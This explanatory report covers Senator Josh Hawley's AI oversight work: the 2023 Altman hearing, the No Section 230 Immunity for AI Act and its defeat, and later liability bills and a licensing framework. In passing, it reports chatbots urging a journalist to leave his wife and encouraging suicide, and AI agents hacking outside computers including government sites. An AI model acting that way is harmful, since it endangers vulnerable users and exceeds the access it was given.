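# Josh Hawley's record on AI oversight, 2023 to 2024

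## The subcommittee and the Sam Altman hearing, May 2023

Josh Hawley is a Republican senator from Missouri. As the state's attorney general, he opened investigations of Google and Facebook before entering the Senate in January 2019. In 2023 and 2024 he was prominent in Congress's early attempts to regulate artificial intelligence, mostly through the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Democrats controlled the Senate, so Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat and also a former state attorney general, chaired the subcommittee. Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party.

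A ranking member usually questions witnesses straight after the chair, and can help plan and lead hearings if the chair is willing. He can introduce bills, as any senator can, but he does not set the agenda and cannot bring a bill to a committee vote on his own. Hawley's influence over the subcommittee's work on AI therefore depended a good deal on Blumenthal, who treated him as a partner.

Much of that work concerned Section 230, a 1996 provision of US communications law. It gives two protections to any "interactive computer service", the statute's term for a website, platform, search engine or similar service. First, courts may not treat the service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else supplied. If a user libels a neighbor on a social network, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not the network. Second, a service is not liable for removing material it considers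 objectionable, provided it acts in good faith.

The first shield does not cover content that a service helps to create, because anyone responsible for creating or developing content, even in part, counts as a provider of it. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Roommates.com, a housing site that made its users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and held that the site had no immunity for asking those questions. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its maker would seem to fall outside the shield too, but in May 2023 neither Congress nor the courts had settled the question.

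### The printing press and the atom bomb

The subcommittee held its first hearing on rules for AI on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three witnesses testified: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticized the field's dominant methods. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal began by playing a recording in which a clone of his voice read an opening statement that ChatGPT had written. He then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and gave Section 230 as an example of a past mistake.

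Hawley's opening statement was short and contained no proposal. He said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might match the invention of the internet in scale or go far beyond it, and he asked whether they would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. He credited the printing press with spreading knowledge and power to ordinary people and leading to greater liberty, and he called the atom bomb a huge breakthrough with terrible consequences that have lasted to this day. He said that nobody in the room knew the answer, because Congress and the American people still had to decide it.

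Hawley's test was whether AI would serve the liberty of the American people or "the power of the few". Nearly all his later questions concerned companies, governments and campaigns that might use AI to steer people, and none concerned weapons or human extinction, despite his comparison to the bomb. Altman preferred the comparison to the printing press ("We think it can be a printing press moment"). Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, later used the bomb comparison to argue for licensing.

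### Predicting voters and holding their attention

In his first round of questions, Hawley cited a research paper by Eric Chu and three colleagues. They had further trained language models on the news that a particular group reads or watches, then used the models to predict how that group would answer survey questions. Hawley called the results remarkably accurate and asked what they meant for elections. He reasoned that if a model can forecast public opinion before anyone surveys the public, companies, governments, campaigns or foreign actors could use the forecasts to fine-tune their messages until they produced the behavior they wanted. He recalled earlier testimony about the effect of Google's search rankings on undecided voters, and thought the new tools were orders of magnitude more powerful.

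The paper does not fully support this argument, because its surveys were about COVID-19 and consumer confidence, and the models predicted the answers of groups, not what would change a person's vote. Altman did not mention this limitation. He said that one of his greatest concerns was the broader ability of models to manipulate and persuade through one-on-one interactive disinformation, and that some regulation would be wise, starting with a requirement that people know when they are talking to an AI. Marcus cited a more relevant study, not yet peer reviewed, which found that people's views shifted when they worked with a language model that had opinions of its own. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data had gone into GPT-4, the company's newest model, so nobody outside could say how it might be biased.

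Hawley then turned from AI's effect on voters to its effect on customers. Google, Meta and other platforms already held enormous amounts of personal data and made their money by competing for attention. He imagined a model trained on that data that could predict exactly what would grab Sam Altman's attention, or his own, and use those predictions to draw responses from each of them. He asked whether people should worry about that.

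Altman agreed that they should, and said other companies were probably doing some of it already. He said OpenAI was not trying to build profiles of its users or get them to use ChatGPT more, because "we don't have an ad-based business model". He would rather they used it less, he said, as the company was short of chips. Marcus replied that closely targeted advertising was certainly coming, and that OpenAI was now working for Microsoft, whose plans he did not know. Later in the hearing Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Altman whether OpenAI would ever sell ads. "I wouldn't say never," Altman answered, though he said he liked the subscription model.

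Sam Altman's account of OpenAI's business no longer holds. In January 2026 the company said it would test advertising in ChatGPT, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described as a major shift. The test began on February 9 with adult users in the United States who were on the free plan or on Go, a low-priced subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company chooses ads by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. By the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) called advertising one pillar of the business. In early December Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, put the annual rate at $3 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT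 Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) noted that this figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping spike and that the rate before the holiday period was $2 billion.

This falls somewhat short of the system Hawley imagined. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, and no ads run near politics or health. Users can turn personalization off. Still, choosing ads based on a person's past conversations is targeting by personal data, which was the substance of Hawley's question. The incentive Altman described has also changed, because a company that sells ads has a reason to want its free users to stay longer.

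### A list of harms and a six-month pause

In a second round of questions near the end of the hearing, Hawley listed the risks he had been keeping track of: loss of jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior, manipulation of opinion, and damage to free elections. He told Montgomery that job loss was not speculative, since IBM had announced that it was "potentially laying off 7,800 people", a third of its non-consumer-facing workforce, because of AI.

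IBM had not announced that. The number comes from an interview with its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, two weeks earlier. *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work* (Ford, 2023) reported that Krishna expected to suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions such as human resources, which employed roughly 26,000 people. He could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30% of them, or 7,800 people, over five years. Part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left. An IBM spokesperson denied even a "blanket hiring 'pause'", according to CRN's *IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs*. IBM was already making job cuts that might reach about 5,000, but it had also hired about 7,000 people in the first quarter. Hawley had therefore presented a five-year forecast of job reductions as an announcement of possible layoffs. His broader point, that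 a large employer already expected AI to do thousands of its jobs, still holds. He moved on to his next subject before Montgomery could correct him.

Hawley also asked about an open letter published in March 2023, which he described as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. He wanted to know whether they were right. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed and that it asked for a pause only on systems beyond GPT-4, while supporting more research on making AI safe. When Hawley pressed him for his view, Marcus said that he cared most about deployment and that nobody should release a system to 100 million people without an outside review.

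Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. But he thought a pause of fixed length was the wrong approach, and asked what would happen when the six months ended. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass. He also expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop, "but we don't see that yet". Hawley responded to that phrase by asking whether Altman was comfortable with everything the current technology might do. Altman said he had only meant that he saw no reason not to train the next model.

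Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley came closest to endorsing the letter calling for one when he asked her whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety standards. She repeated that safety should have priority. Blumenthal plainly disagreed with the letter. He said that the rest of the world would not wait, that adversaries were moving ahead, and that a "flat stop sign" would amount to sticking one's head in the sand. Booker thought debating a pause was pointless because no body existed that could enforce one.

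### Agencies or lawsuits

By then, a new federal agency with the power to license AI had become the favorite remedy at the hearing. Altman had suggested in his opening statement that the government might require licenses and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Graham made the fullest case for the agency of any senator. He said statutes, the courts and agencies were the three time-tested ways to protect consumers from a product. Nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, he said, because a commission governs how to build one and issues the license. He wanted the same for AI, with an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" that could also put a company out of business by revoking its license.

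Altman and Marcus agreed at every step, but Montgomery did not. IBM wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, and she would say only that some tools might need a license. Under friendlier questioning from Booker, she acknowledged that she could also imagine a need for a specialized agency.

Graham wanted both an agency and a right for people to sue. He described a mother who calls a social media company three times about the bullying of her child, gets no answer, loses the child to suicide and then finds that Section 230 bars her claim. He asked Altman whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI under existing law. Altman first said that this was beyond his legal expertise. He then said yes, he thought companies needed to bear clear responsibility, and added that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection.

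Marcus and Blumenthal warned about agencies before Hawley did. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who favored an agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it, and described rules so burdensome that only the big companies could comply. Blumenthal then drew on his years as a prosecutor and state attorney general. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but if those agencies lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". He estimated that government regulation had five failures for every success.

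Hawley's objection to an agency was more fundamental than Blumenthal's because more funding would not resolve it. He said an agency might work, but that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the country's history for 100 years. He gave no examples. As an alternative, he asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He suggested that Congress pass a statute with a private right of action, which would let people who had been harmed go to court without waiting for a government agency. It would be broad and would allow class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together. Anyone who had received medical or election misinformation from an AI system could bring the evidence before a court, an approach he likened to crowdsourcing.

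Altman apologized for his ignorance and asked Hawley, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley answered that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but that he did not think any federal law guaranteed people harmed by generative AI the right to sue. Altman said he still thought plenty of other laws would let people sue when a technology harmed them, unless he was misunderstanding how things worked. He added that if Hawley was asking whether clearer laws and consumer protections for AI would be good, his answer was "definitely yes".

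Marcus was less agreeable. He said existing laws were written long before AI and did not give enough coverage. He thought Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy but would be too slow to affect many of the things people cared about. Hawley interrupted to ask whether he thought it would be slower than Congress. Marcus said that in some ways it would be, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation was a powerful tool, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

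Marcus said he didn't want to rule out lawsuits, but that existing law had gaps. He said the country didn't really have applicable laws in areas such as copyright. The law had ways of thinking about a single falsehood, he said, but not about the billions of pieces of misinformation that a foreign or domestic actor might put out. He added that in many situations nobody would know which laws applied, and that nobody knew for certain whether Section 230 covered generative AI. Hawley said Congress could fix that and could easily write that Section 230 does not apply. Marcus called this an important start.

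Montgomery was the last to answer. Blumenthal suggested to her that the duty of care IBM supported, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, fitted well with a private right of action. She agreed, and added that under current law a company that discriminates in lending or hiring because it relied on an AI tool is already responsible, just as if a person had made the decision.

Hawley had the stronger argument about speed. A company that expects to lose a large case in ten years has a reason to be careful now, and Congress had not managed to pass even the national privacy law that several senators at the hearing said they wanted. Marcus's point about gaps is harder to answer. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice and falls ill has an injury and someone to sue, but it is much less clear who would sue, and for how much, when many fabricated stories leave an electorate slightly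 worse informed. Class actions help when many people have each suffered a small loss, but someone still has to prove the loss and trace it to a particular company. Courts also normally act after the damage, whereas Marcus wanted a review before release, like the one new drugs go through. Lawsuits are not a bad idea, but they are a weak replacement for an agency on elections, the area that had worried Hawley most in his first round.

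His preference predated 2023. In June 2019, less than six months after he joined the Senate, Hawley introduced the Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act. It would have stripped the largest platforms of their Section 230 immunity from suits over users' posts unless they could satisfy the Federal Trade Commission that they moderated content without political bias. That bill fits his 2023 argument poorly because it made a federal agency the gatekeeper. In February 2020 Hawley proposed moving the commission into the Justice Department, complaining that it lacked the power to deal with big technology companies. That June he introduced a bill that fits better because it gave the commission no role. Large platforms would have had to promise to moderate in good faith, and a user who thought a platform had broken the promise could have sued it for $5,000 plus legal fees.

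None of these proposals became law. Four weeks after the Altman hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, with which Hawley again sought oversight through the courts, this time for AI. By September he had also endorsed a licensing body.

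## The bill to deny generative AI Section 230 immunity, June to December 2023

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on June 14, 2023. The bill is about a page long and would have added one exception and one definition to Section 230. The exception, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), covers any civil claim or criminal charge under federal or state law against an interactive computer service when the conduct at issue "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by that service.

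The bill would have added generative AI to Section 230's short list of exceptions. Federal criminal law has been on that list since 1996, so the bill's reference to criminal charges would have affected only state prosecutions. Most private suits over harmful content, such as those for defamation or invasion of privacy, also rest on state law.

The senators kept the protection for removing objectionable material in good faith, even where AI helped make the decision. A service would have lost its other Section 230 protections wherever the exception applied, including a little-known one for companies that supply filtering tools to others. The exception applied only to providers, so users who pass on other people's content would have kept their protection.

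Hawley and Blumenthal defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. A system with this capability meets the definition even if it generated nothing in the case at hand. The word "and" is also a problem because, read literally, it would exclude a chatbot that produces only text, which the sponsors can't have intended.

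The phrase "involves the use or provision" is even looser. A company provides generative AI when it offers the public a chatbot, and uses it when it runs a model for its own purposes, such as sorting posts. The text does not require the AI to have written the offending words or caused the harm. Within weeks, lawyers at the firm Proskauer pointed out that the sponsors talked about "AI companies" while their bill seemed to cover any online service with some generative AI built in. The lawyers suspected that the drafters had not meant to go so far.

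### A lost defense, not a new claim

The bill would only remove one of an AI company's legal defenses. It creates no right to sue, imposes no duty on AI companies, and sets no damages, so a plaintiff would still need a claim under some other law.

The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) describes the bill more generously. It says the bill would remove immunity and also "empower" people harmed by generative AI to sue its makers in federal or state court. The first news report, Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* (2023), repeated the promise of lawsuits as if it were a separate provision. The bill would help people sue only by removing a defense that AI companies could otherwise raise. S. 1993 would not have changed who can sue in federal court, which can usually hear a defamation suit only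 if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.

S. 1993 was much narrower than the federal right to sue that Hawley had proposed to Altman in May. The bill would not have given a claim to anyone who lacked one under existing law.

### Three cases

Suppose a chatbot tells a journalist that a named accountant embezzled money, when nobody has ever accused him of anything, and he sues the company for defamation. Under existing law, Section 230 protects the company only if someone else provided the information. The company could argue that its model merely rearranged other people's writing, but it would probably lose because none of that writing contained the accusation. No court had ruled on the question in 2023. Under S. 1993, the company could not make that argument. The accountant would still have to prove that the statement was false, that the company was at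 fault, and in many cases that he suffered some loss. The bill would have spared him only the work of overcoming a Section 230 defense that would probably have failed anyway. It would have helped him more if the chatbot had accurately summarized a false newspaper story, because then the company could point to the newspaper as the source.

Suppose a social network offers an image generator, and a user makes a fake nude picture of a classmate with it and posts it there. Existing law is less clear in this case. The classmate would argue that the network helped create the image, so it isn't solely someone else's content. The network would answer that it supplied a neutral tool and that the user chose the victim, wrote the prompt and posted the result. The Roommates.com court, which denied the housing site immunity for its own questions, asked whether a site had contributed to what made the content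 unlawful, and a judge could rule either way on an image generator under that test. S. 1993 would remove the network's immunity, but the classmate would still have to show that the network had broken a law, such as a state privacy law. If the user had instead posted the picture on a network whose AI played no part in making it, that network would have kept its immunity.

The sponsors used deepfakes as their example, and that is where the bill would have done the most good. Hawley told the Missouri radio network Missourinet that he would want to sue an AI company if it used pictures of his children to make a harmful fake video. "I'm not gonna wait for some government agency to do anything," he said (*Hawley co-sponsors bill to strip immunity from artificial intelligence companies*).

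The bill has an awkward result in the last case, where a user writes a post falsely accusing a neighbor of theft, the platform's AI tool corrects the grammar, and the user publishes it. Existing law protects the platform. The Roommates.com court said that a site keeps its immunity when it corrects spelling or trims a user's text, as long as the edits are unrelated to what makes the text illegal. A site that deleted "not" from "he did not steal it" would lose that immunity. Under S. 1993, the neighbor could argue that publishing the post involved the platform's generative AI, and on the bill's plain wording he would be right. The platform would then have to defend itself in court over a user's lie, even though its software had only corrected the grammar. A judge might read "involves" more narrowly and require some link between the AI and the wrong, but that limit is not in the bill's text.

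### Whether the law needed changing

Many people thought in 2023 that Section 230 already excluded generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in February, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether YouTube was responsible for recommending Islamic State videos. He said AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content and is not protected. But he was setting up a question about recommendations and asked the lawyer to assume the point was right, and remarks from the bench are not binding. The Court decided the case in May, two days after the Altman hearing, without interpreting Section 230.

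Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, and Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman from California, who wrote Section 230, agreed with Gorsuch's assumption. They held that generative AI tools create new content, which their makers at least partly develop. The lawyer Jess Miers disagreed, arguing that ChatGPT works much like a search engine or autocomplete, which courts have protected. Proskauer laid out a related argument that a generative tool is not an independent author and only arranges third-party training data in response to a user's request.

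This defense is weakest in the cases people worried about most, where a chatbot makes up a crime. A search engine shows a page that somebody wrote, so the injured person can in principle sue the writer, but a crime invented by a chatbot has no writer to sue. The comparison with search engines works better when a chatbot quotes or summarizes a source, and a court could reasonably treat the two kinds of answer differently.

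Hawley had told Altman in May that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI. If he was right, S. 1993 would only have confirmed existing law for chatbots, and its main practical effect would have been on ordinary platforms with AI features, which did have immunity to lose. Confirmation still has some value, because an early fight over immunity can take years and several appeals, and a plaintiff with little money may give up or settle before it ends. In support of the bill, Hawley said that Congress should not repeat with AI the mistake it had made with social media, and that victims "deserve their day in court". Blumenthal called the bill a first step and wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their business decisions while they were still developing their products.

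### The coalition letter

On December 11, as Hawley prepared to take the bill to the Senate floor, ten organizations wrote to the Senate's two party leaders to oppose it. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that seldom sides with the other two. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank that also signed, published the letter.

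The coalition mainly objected that the bill was too broad. The definition of generative AI could cover autocomplete, autocorrect and perhaps grammar checkers, and the exception to immunity applied even if the AI contributed nothing unlawful. In one of the letter's examples, a musician writes libelous lyrics and has an AI tool sing them. The toolmaker would lose its immunity even though the musician wrote every word. The signatories added that a platform cannot tell whether a user made a post with the platform's own AI, since people save and copy text, so it would have to drop its AI tools or risk a suit over every post it hosted.

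They were right about the musician, but they overstated the argument when they said that a platform offering grammar suggestions could face liability for all its users' posts. For the bill to apply, the conduct behind the claim must involve the AI, and it is hard to see how publishing a post written without the grammar tool would meet that condition. A platform that loses immunity can also still win the case. The letter's better point is about legal costs. Section 230 lets a judge dismiss a weak suit at the start. Under the bill, a plaintiff who could plausibly allege that AI was somehow involved would get past that stage and might extract a settlement for a claim with no merit.

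S. 1993 would also make content moderation harder to defend in court. Platforms increasingly use AI to find posts that break their rules, and when a user sues over a removal, courts usually dismiss the suit under Section 230's publisher shield. The bill would take away that shield if generative AI had helped with the removal. The good-faith protection would remain, but good faith is a question of fact, so the platform might have to hand over documents and question witnesses before it could win. The signatories also doubted that anyone could establish the good faith of an AI.

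The R Street Institute and its fellow signatories also made a more political objection, about state law. In March 2023 a Texas legislator had introduced a bill to make websites liable for giving Texans access to information that helps them obtain an abortion. Section 230 would have blocked such a law, but the signatories said that under S. 1993 Texas could have enforced it against any service that included the kind of AI the bill covered. They did not mention that the First Amendment would still have been an obstacle. Finally, they pointed out that S. 1993 could protect the wrong person. If Section 230 did cover AI output, as the sponsors feared, a user who tricked ChatGPT into libeling someone and then reposted the result would keep his immunity, while OpenAI would lose its own.

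Hawley and Blumenthal could have met most of these objections by limiting the exception to content that a service's own AI had generated or helped make unlawful. That would have covered the invented crime and the deepfake, but the neighbor would have had to sue the person who lied about him.

### December 13, 2023

The Senate had sent S. 1993 to its Commerce Committee, which had not taken it up. Hawley tried to bypass the committee by asking for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* reported rumors of earlier attempts to clear the bill privately with every senator's office. Techdirt is a technology blog whose sister organization, the Copia Institute, had signed the coalition letter.

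Hawley made his request on the floor on December 13. His speech, in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), was mostly about children. He described a Microsoft chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife, and another that asked a user, who later killed himself, why he had not done so sooner. Hawley said that 58 percent of children had used generative AI in the past year and that almost 30 percent had used it for anxiety or other mental health problems. This time he described his bill accurately, saying that it contained no regulation or new standards and "just removes government protection."

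His account of existing law was less accurate. He said parents could not sue, or even be heard, if a chatbot recommended suicide to their child, because the government had given the company immunity. That contradicted what he had told Altman in May. He also said he had asked every company that testified to the Judiciary Committee that year whether Section 230 covered its AI, and that all had answered no. But at the May hearing, Altman said only that OpenAI was not claiming the protection, and Marcus said nobody knew for certain.

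Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected that nobody had debated the bill, no witness had testified about its effects, and the committee had never considered it. He also said that American AI startups had raised over $38 billion that year, more than 14 times the Chinese figure, and that he wanted to keep that lead. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad but preferred targeted changes, like the 2017 bill against websites that profited from sex trafficking, which had attracted 70 Senate cosponsors. He suggested taking immunity away from platforms that censor their users.

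Cruz had once said that instead of looking for a thousand ways to regulate the big technology companies, Congress might simply let people go to court. Hawley asked him why AI would be any different. Cruz said he was still open to using focused liability to change companies' behavior, but that "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on every company working on AI was not prudent policy. Hawley replied that he wanted AI companies to be as liable as other companies, not more so, and gave the example of Johnson & Johnson, which people had sued over asbestos in baby powder.

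Cruz had the stronger argument on procedure, because six months after its introduction, a bill that might have changed the legal position of most large websites had not had a hearing of its own. He didn't really answer on substance, since he never said which AI harms should lead to lawsuits. Hawley complained at length about social media companies that censor users and break their own terms of service, although his bill kept the good-faith protection for removing posts.

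Cruz's objection alone was enough to block the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). The Senate held no vote, so the number of senators who supported the bill is unknown. Techdirt had heard that no Democrat was interested in opposing it, which would make Cruz's objection more decisive than it looks. In a statement on the day of the objection, *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), Hawley's office named Cruz as the senator who had blocked the bill. The bill stayed in the Commerce Committee and expired with that Congress in January 2025.

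### The courts since then

In May 2025 two American courts issued early rulings on harm from chatbots. In one case, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI nine days before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, S. 1993. A Georgia judge ruled for the company on ordinary defamation grounds: the journalist had not believed the story, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had admitted suffering no loss. The bill would not have helped him, because the ruling did not rest on Section 230.

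Hawley had said the other case could not happen. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In its motion to dismiss, the company relied mainly on the First Amendment and did not invoke Section 230. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including some that treated the app as a defective product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

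Neither judge decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's words, because neither company invoked it at that stage. Their lawyers may have thought the defense weak, or may not have wanted to be the ones to raise it. Garcia got a good part of what Hawley had wanted for parents without any change to Section 230. She needed a court willing to apply to software the law of product liability, which holds makers responsible for defective products.

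### The later liability bills

On September 30, 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced Hawley's next liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes a federal cause of action for people harmed by an AI system. The bill is much closer than S. 1993 to what Hawley proposed in May 2023, because it would give plaintiffs a claim of their own instead of weakening AI companies' defense. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley said that parents can sue the manufacturer if a defective toy car breaks and hurts their child, and asked why AI should be any different.

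A year later he was still asking Congress to make AI companies liable, now for hacking. Several companies had disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computers, including government websites. Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may give no clear answer about who is responsible. At a hearing Hawley chaired on September 30, 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said one reason is that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human criminals in mind. But Ohm also thought ordinary state injury law could resolve much of the question of liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

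The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the bill would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary, gave the details. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

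"Should have known" is a low bar for a crime because it requires only carelessness. A few days earlier, Hawley had spoken of punishing reckless design, which is harder to prove. The standard also matters more than it would have in 2023, since every leading model can now hack to some degree and its developer knows it. In practice, most cases would depend on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

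The bill was still a proposal when Hawley and Murphy announced it, and Hawley's own party did not support him. President Trump had just obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI executives, which he called "morally binding". Roll Call reported that Republican senators at Hawley's hearing mostly talked about the need to stay ahead of China, as Cruz had in December 2023.

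## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, June 2023 to its successor bill

On June 7, 2023, Hawley announced five principles for AI legislation. The first was a private right of action, which he had argued for in May. He also wanted to stop AI models from gathering sensitive personal data without consent, keep companies from offering generative AI to children, and block both imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. The last principle was to require AI companies to get a license, although three weeks earlier he had told Altman that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them.

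*Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), a release from his office, includes one sentence on licensing, which would require a license for anyone "working on generative AI models." Hawley made no exception for small projects, so a student adapting a free model would have needed a license just as OpenAI would. He did not name a body to issue the licenses or explain how it would avoid regulatory capture. In an interview with Axios for *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat*, he talked about giving individuals "real power" and predicted that rich companies would "circle the wagons" against new rules, as they had over social media.

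### The letter to Meta

The day before, Hawley and Blumenthal had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about LLaMA, a large language model that Meta had released to approved researchers in February. Within days of that release, the full model had appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. The senators asked what risks Meta had assessed beforehand, how many researchers it had approved, whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' posts (Josh Hawley's office, 2023).

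The senators took the case for open models seriously, writing that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can download, and that centralizing AI "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms". They still concluded that, at least for now, centralized models were easier to control, because a company can update its own service when people abuse it but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. As an example, they said ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it. That compares a finished product with a raw research model, although part of their complaint was that Meta had let the raw model out. They also misreported a statistic, writing that pornographic deepfakes feature women 96% of the time. The headline they cited was about the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

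Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI. The letter had no legal force, but its signatories were about to propose a licensing system, which is hard to reconcile with models that their makers cannot recall.

### Who controls the technology

On July 25 the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who helped develop modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Hawley did not ask about the warning. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, his "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI.

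Hawley first asked Amodei about Anthropic's investors. The press had reported that Google put $300 million into Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%, which Amodei said sounded broadly correct. Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into its search engine. Amodei said that wasn't happening at present and that he couldn't speak to the future. When Amodei explained that Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, including one against misinformation, Hawley asked whether the company also told it "not to help massive companies make a profit". He said Google would consider it perfectly ethical to hold people's attention for as long as possible. This was a good point, and it is a problem for licensing too, since a model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still serve its owner's interests at the public's expense.

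In his second round of questions, Hawley asked where most AI chips came from and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply. Russell said that if it happened tomorrow, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble". Hawley wanted to separate American supply chains from China wherever possible. He then turned to a *Wall Street Journal* article about Kenyan contractors who were paid an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour to screen descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT. He called this old-fashioned labor exploitation and asked how common the practice was. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic. He believed its contractors drew more than 75% of their workers from the United States and Canada.

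Finally, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell wanted an agency and a rule removing systems from the market if they did certain unacceptable things. Bengio wanted the country to spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable. Amodei wanted mandatory testing and did not mind whether a new or an existing agency ran it, as long as it was in place by about 2025 or 2026. Hawley also suggested giving Americans a property right in their personal data and making AI companies pay for it. Bengio replied that it is often impossible to trace a model's output to a particular piece of data.

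### The framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a five-part outline of about a page, on September 8, 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, has the framework's full text under *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

The first and longest part would create an independent oversight body to license AI. Companies would have to register with it if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would give the body information about its models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and work with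 other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules. The body would also report on AI's economic effects, including those on jobs. To limit regulatory capture, the senators included strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff.

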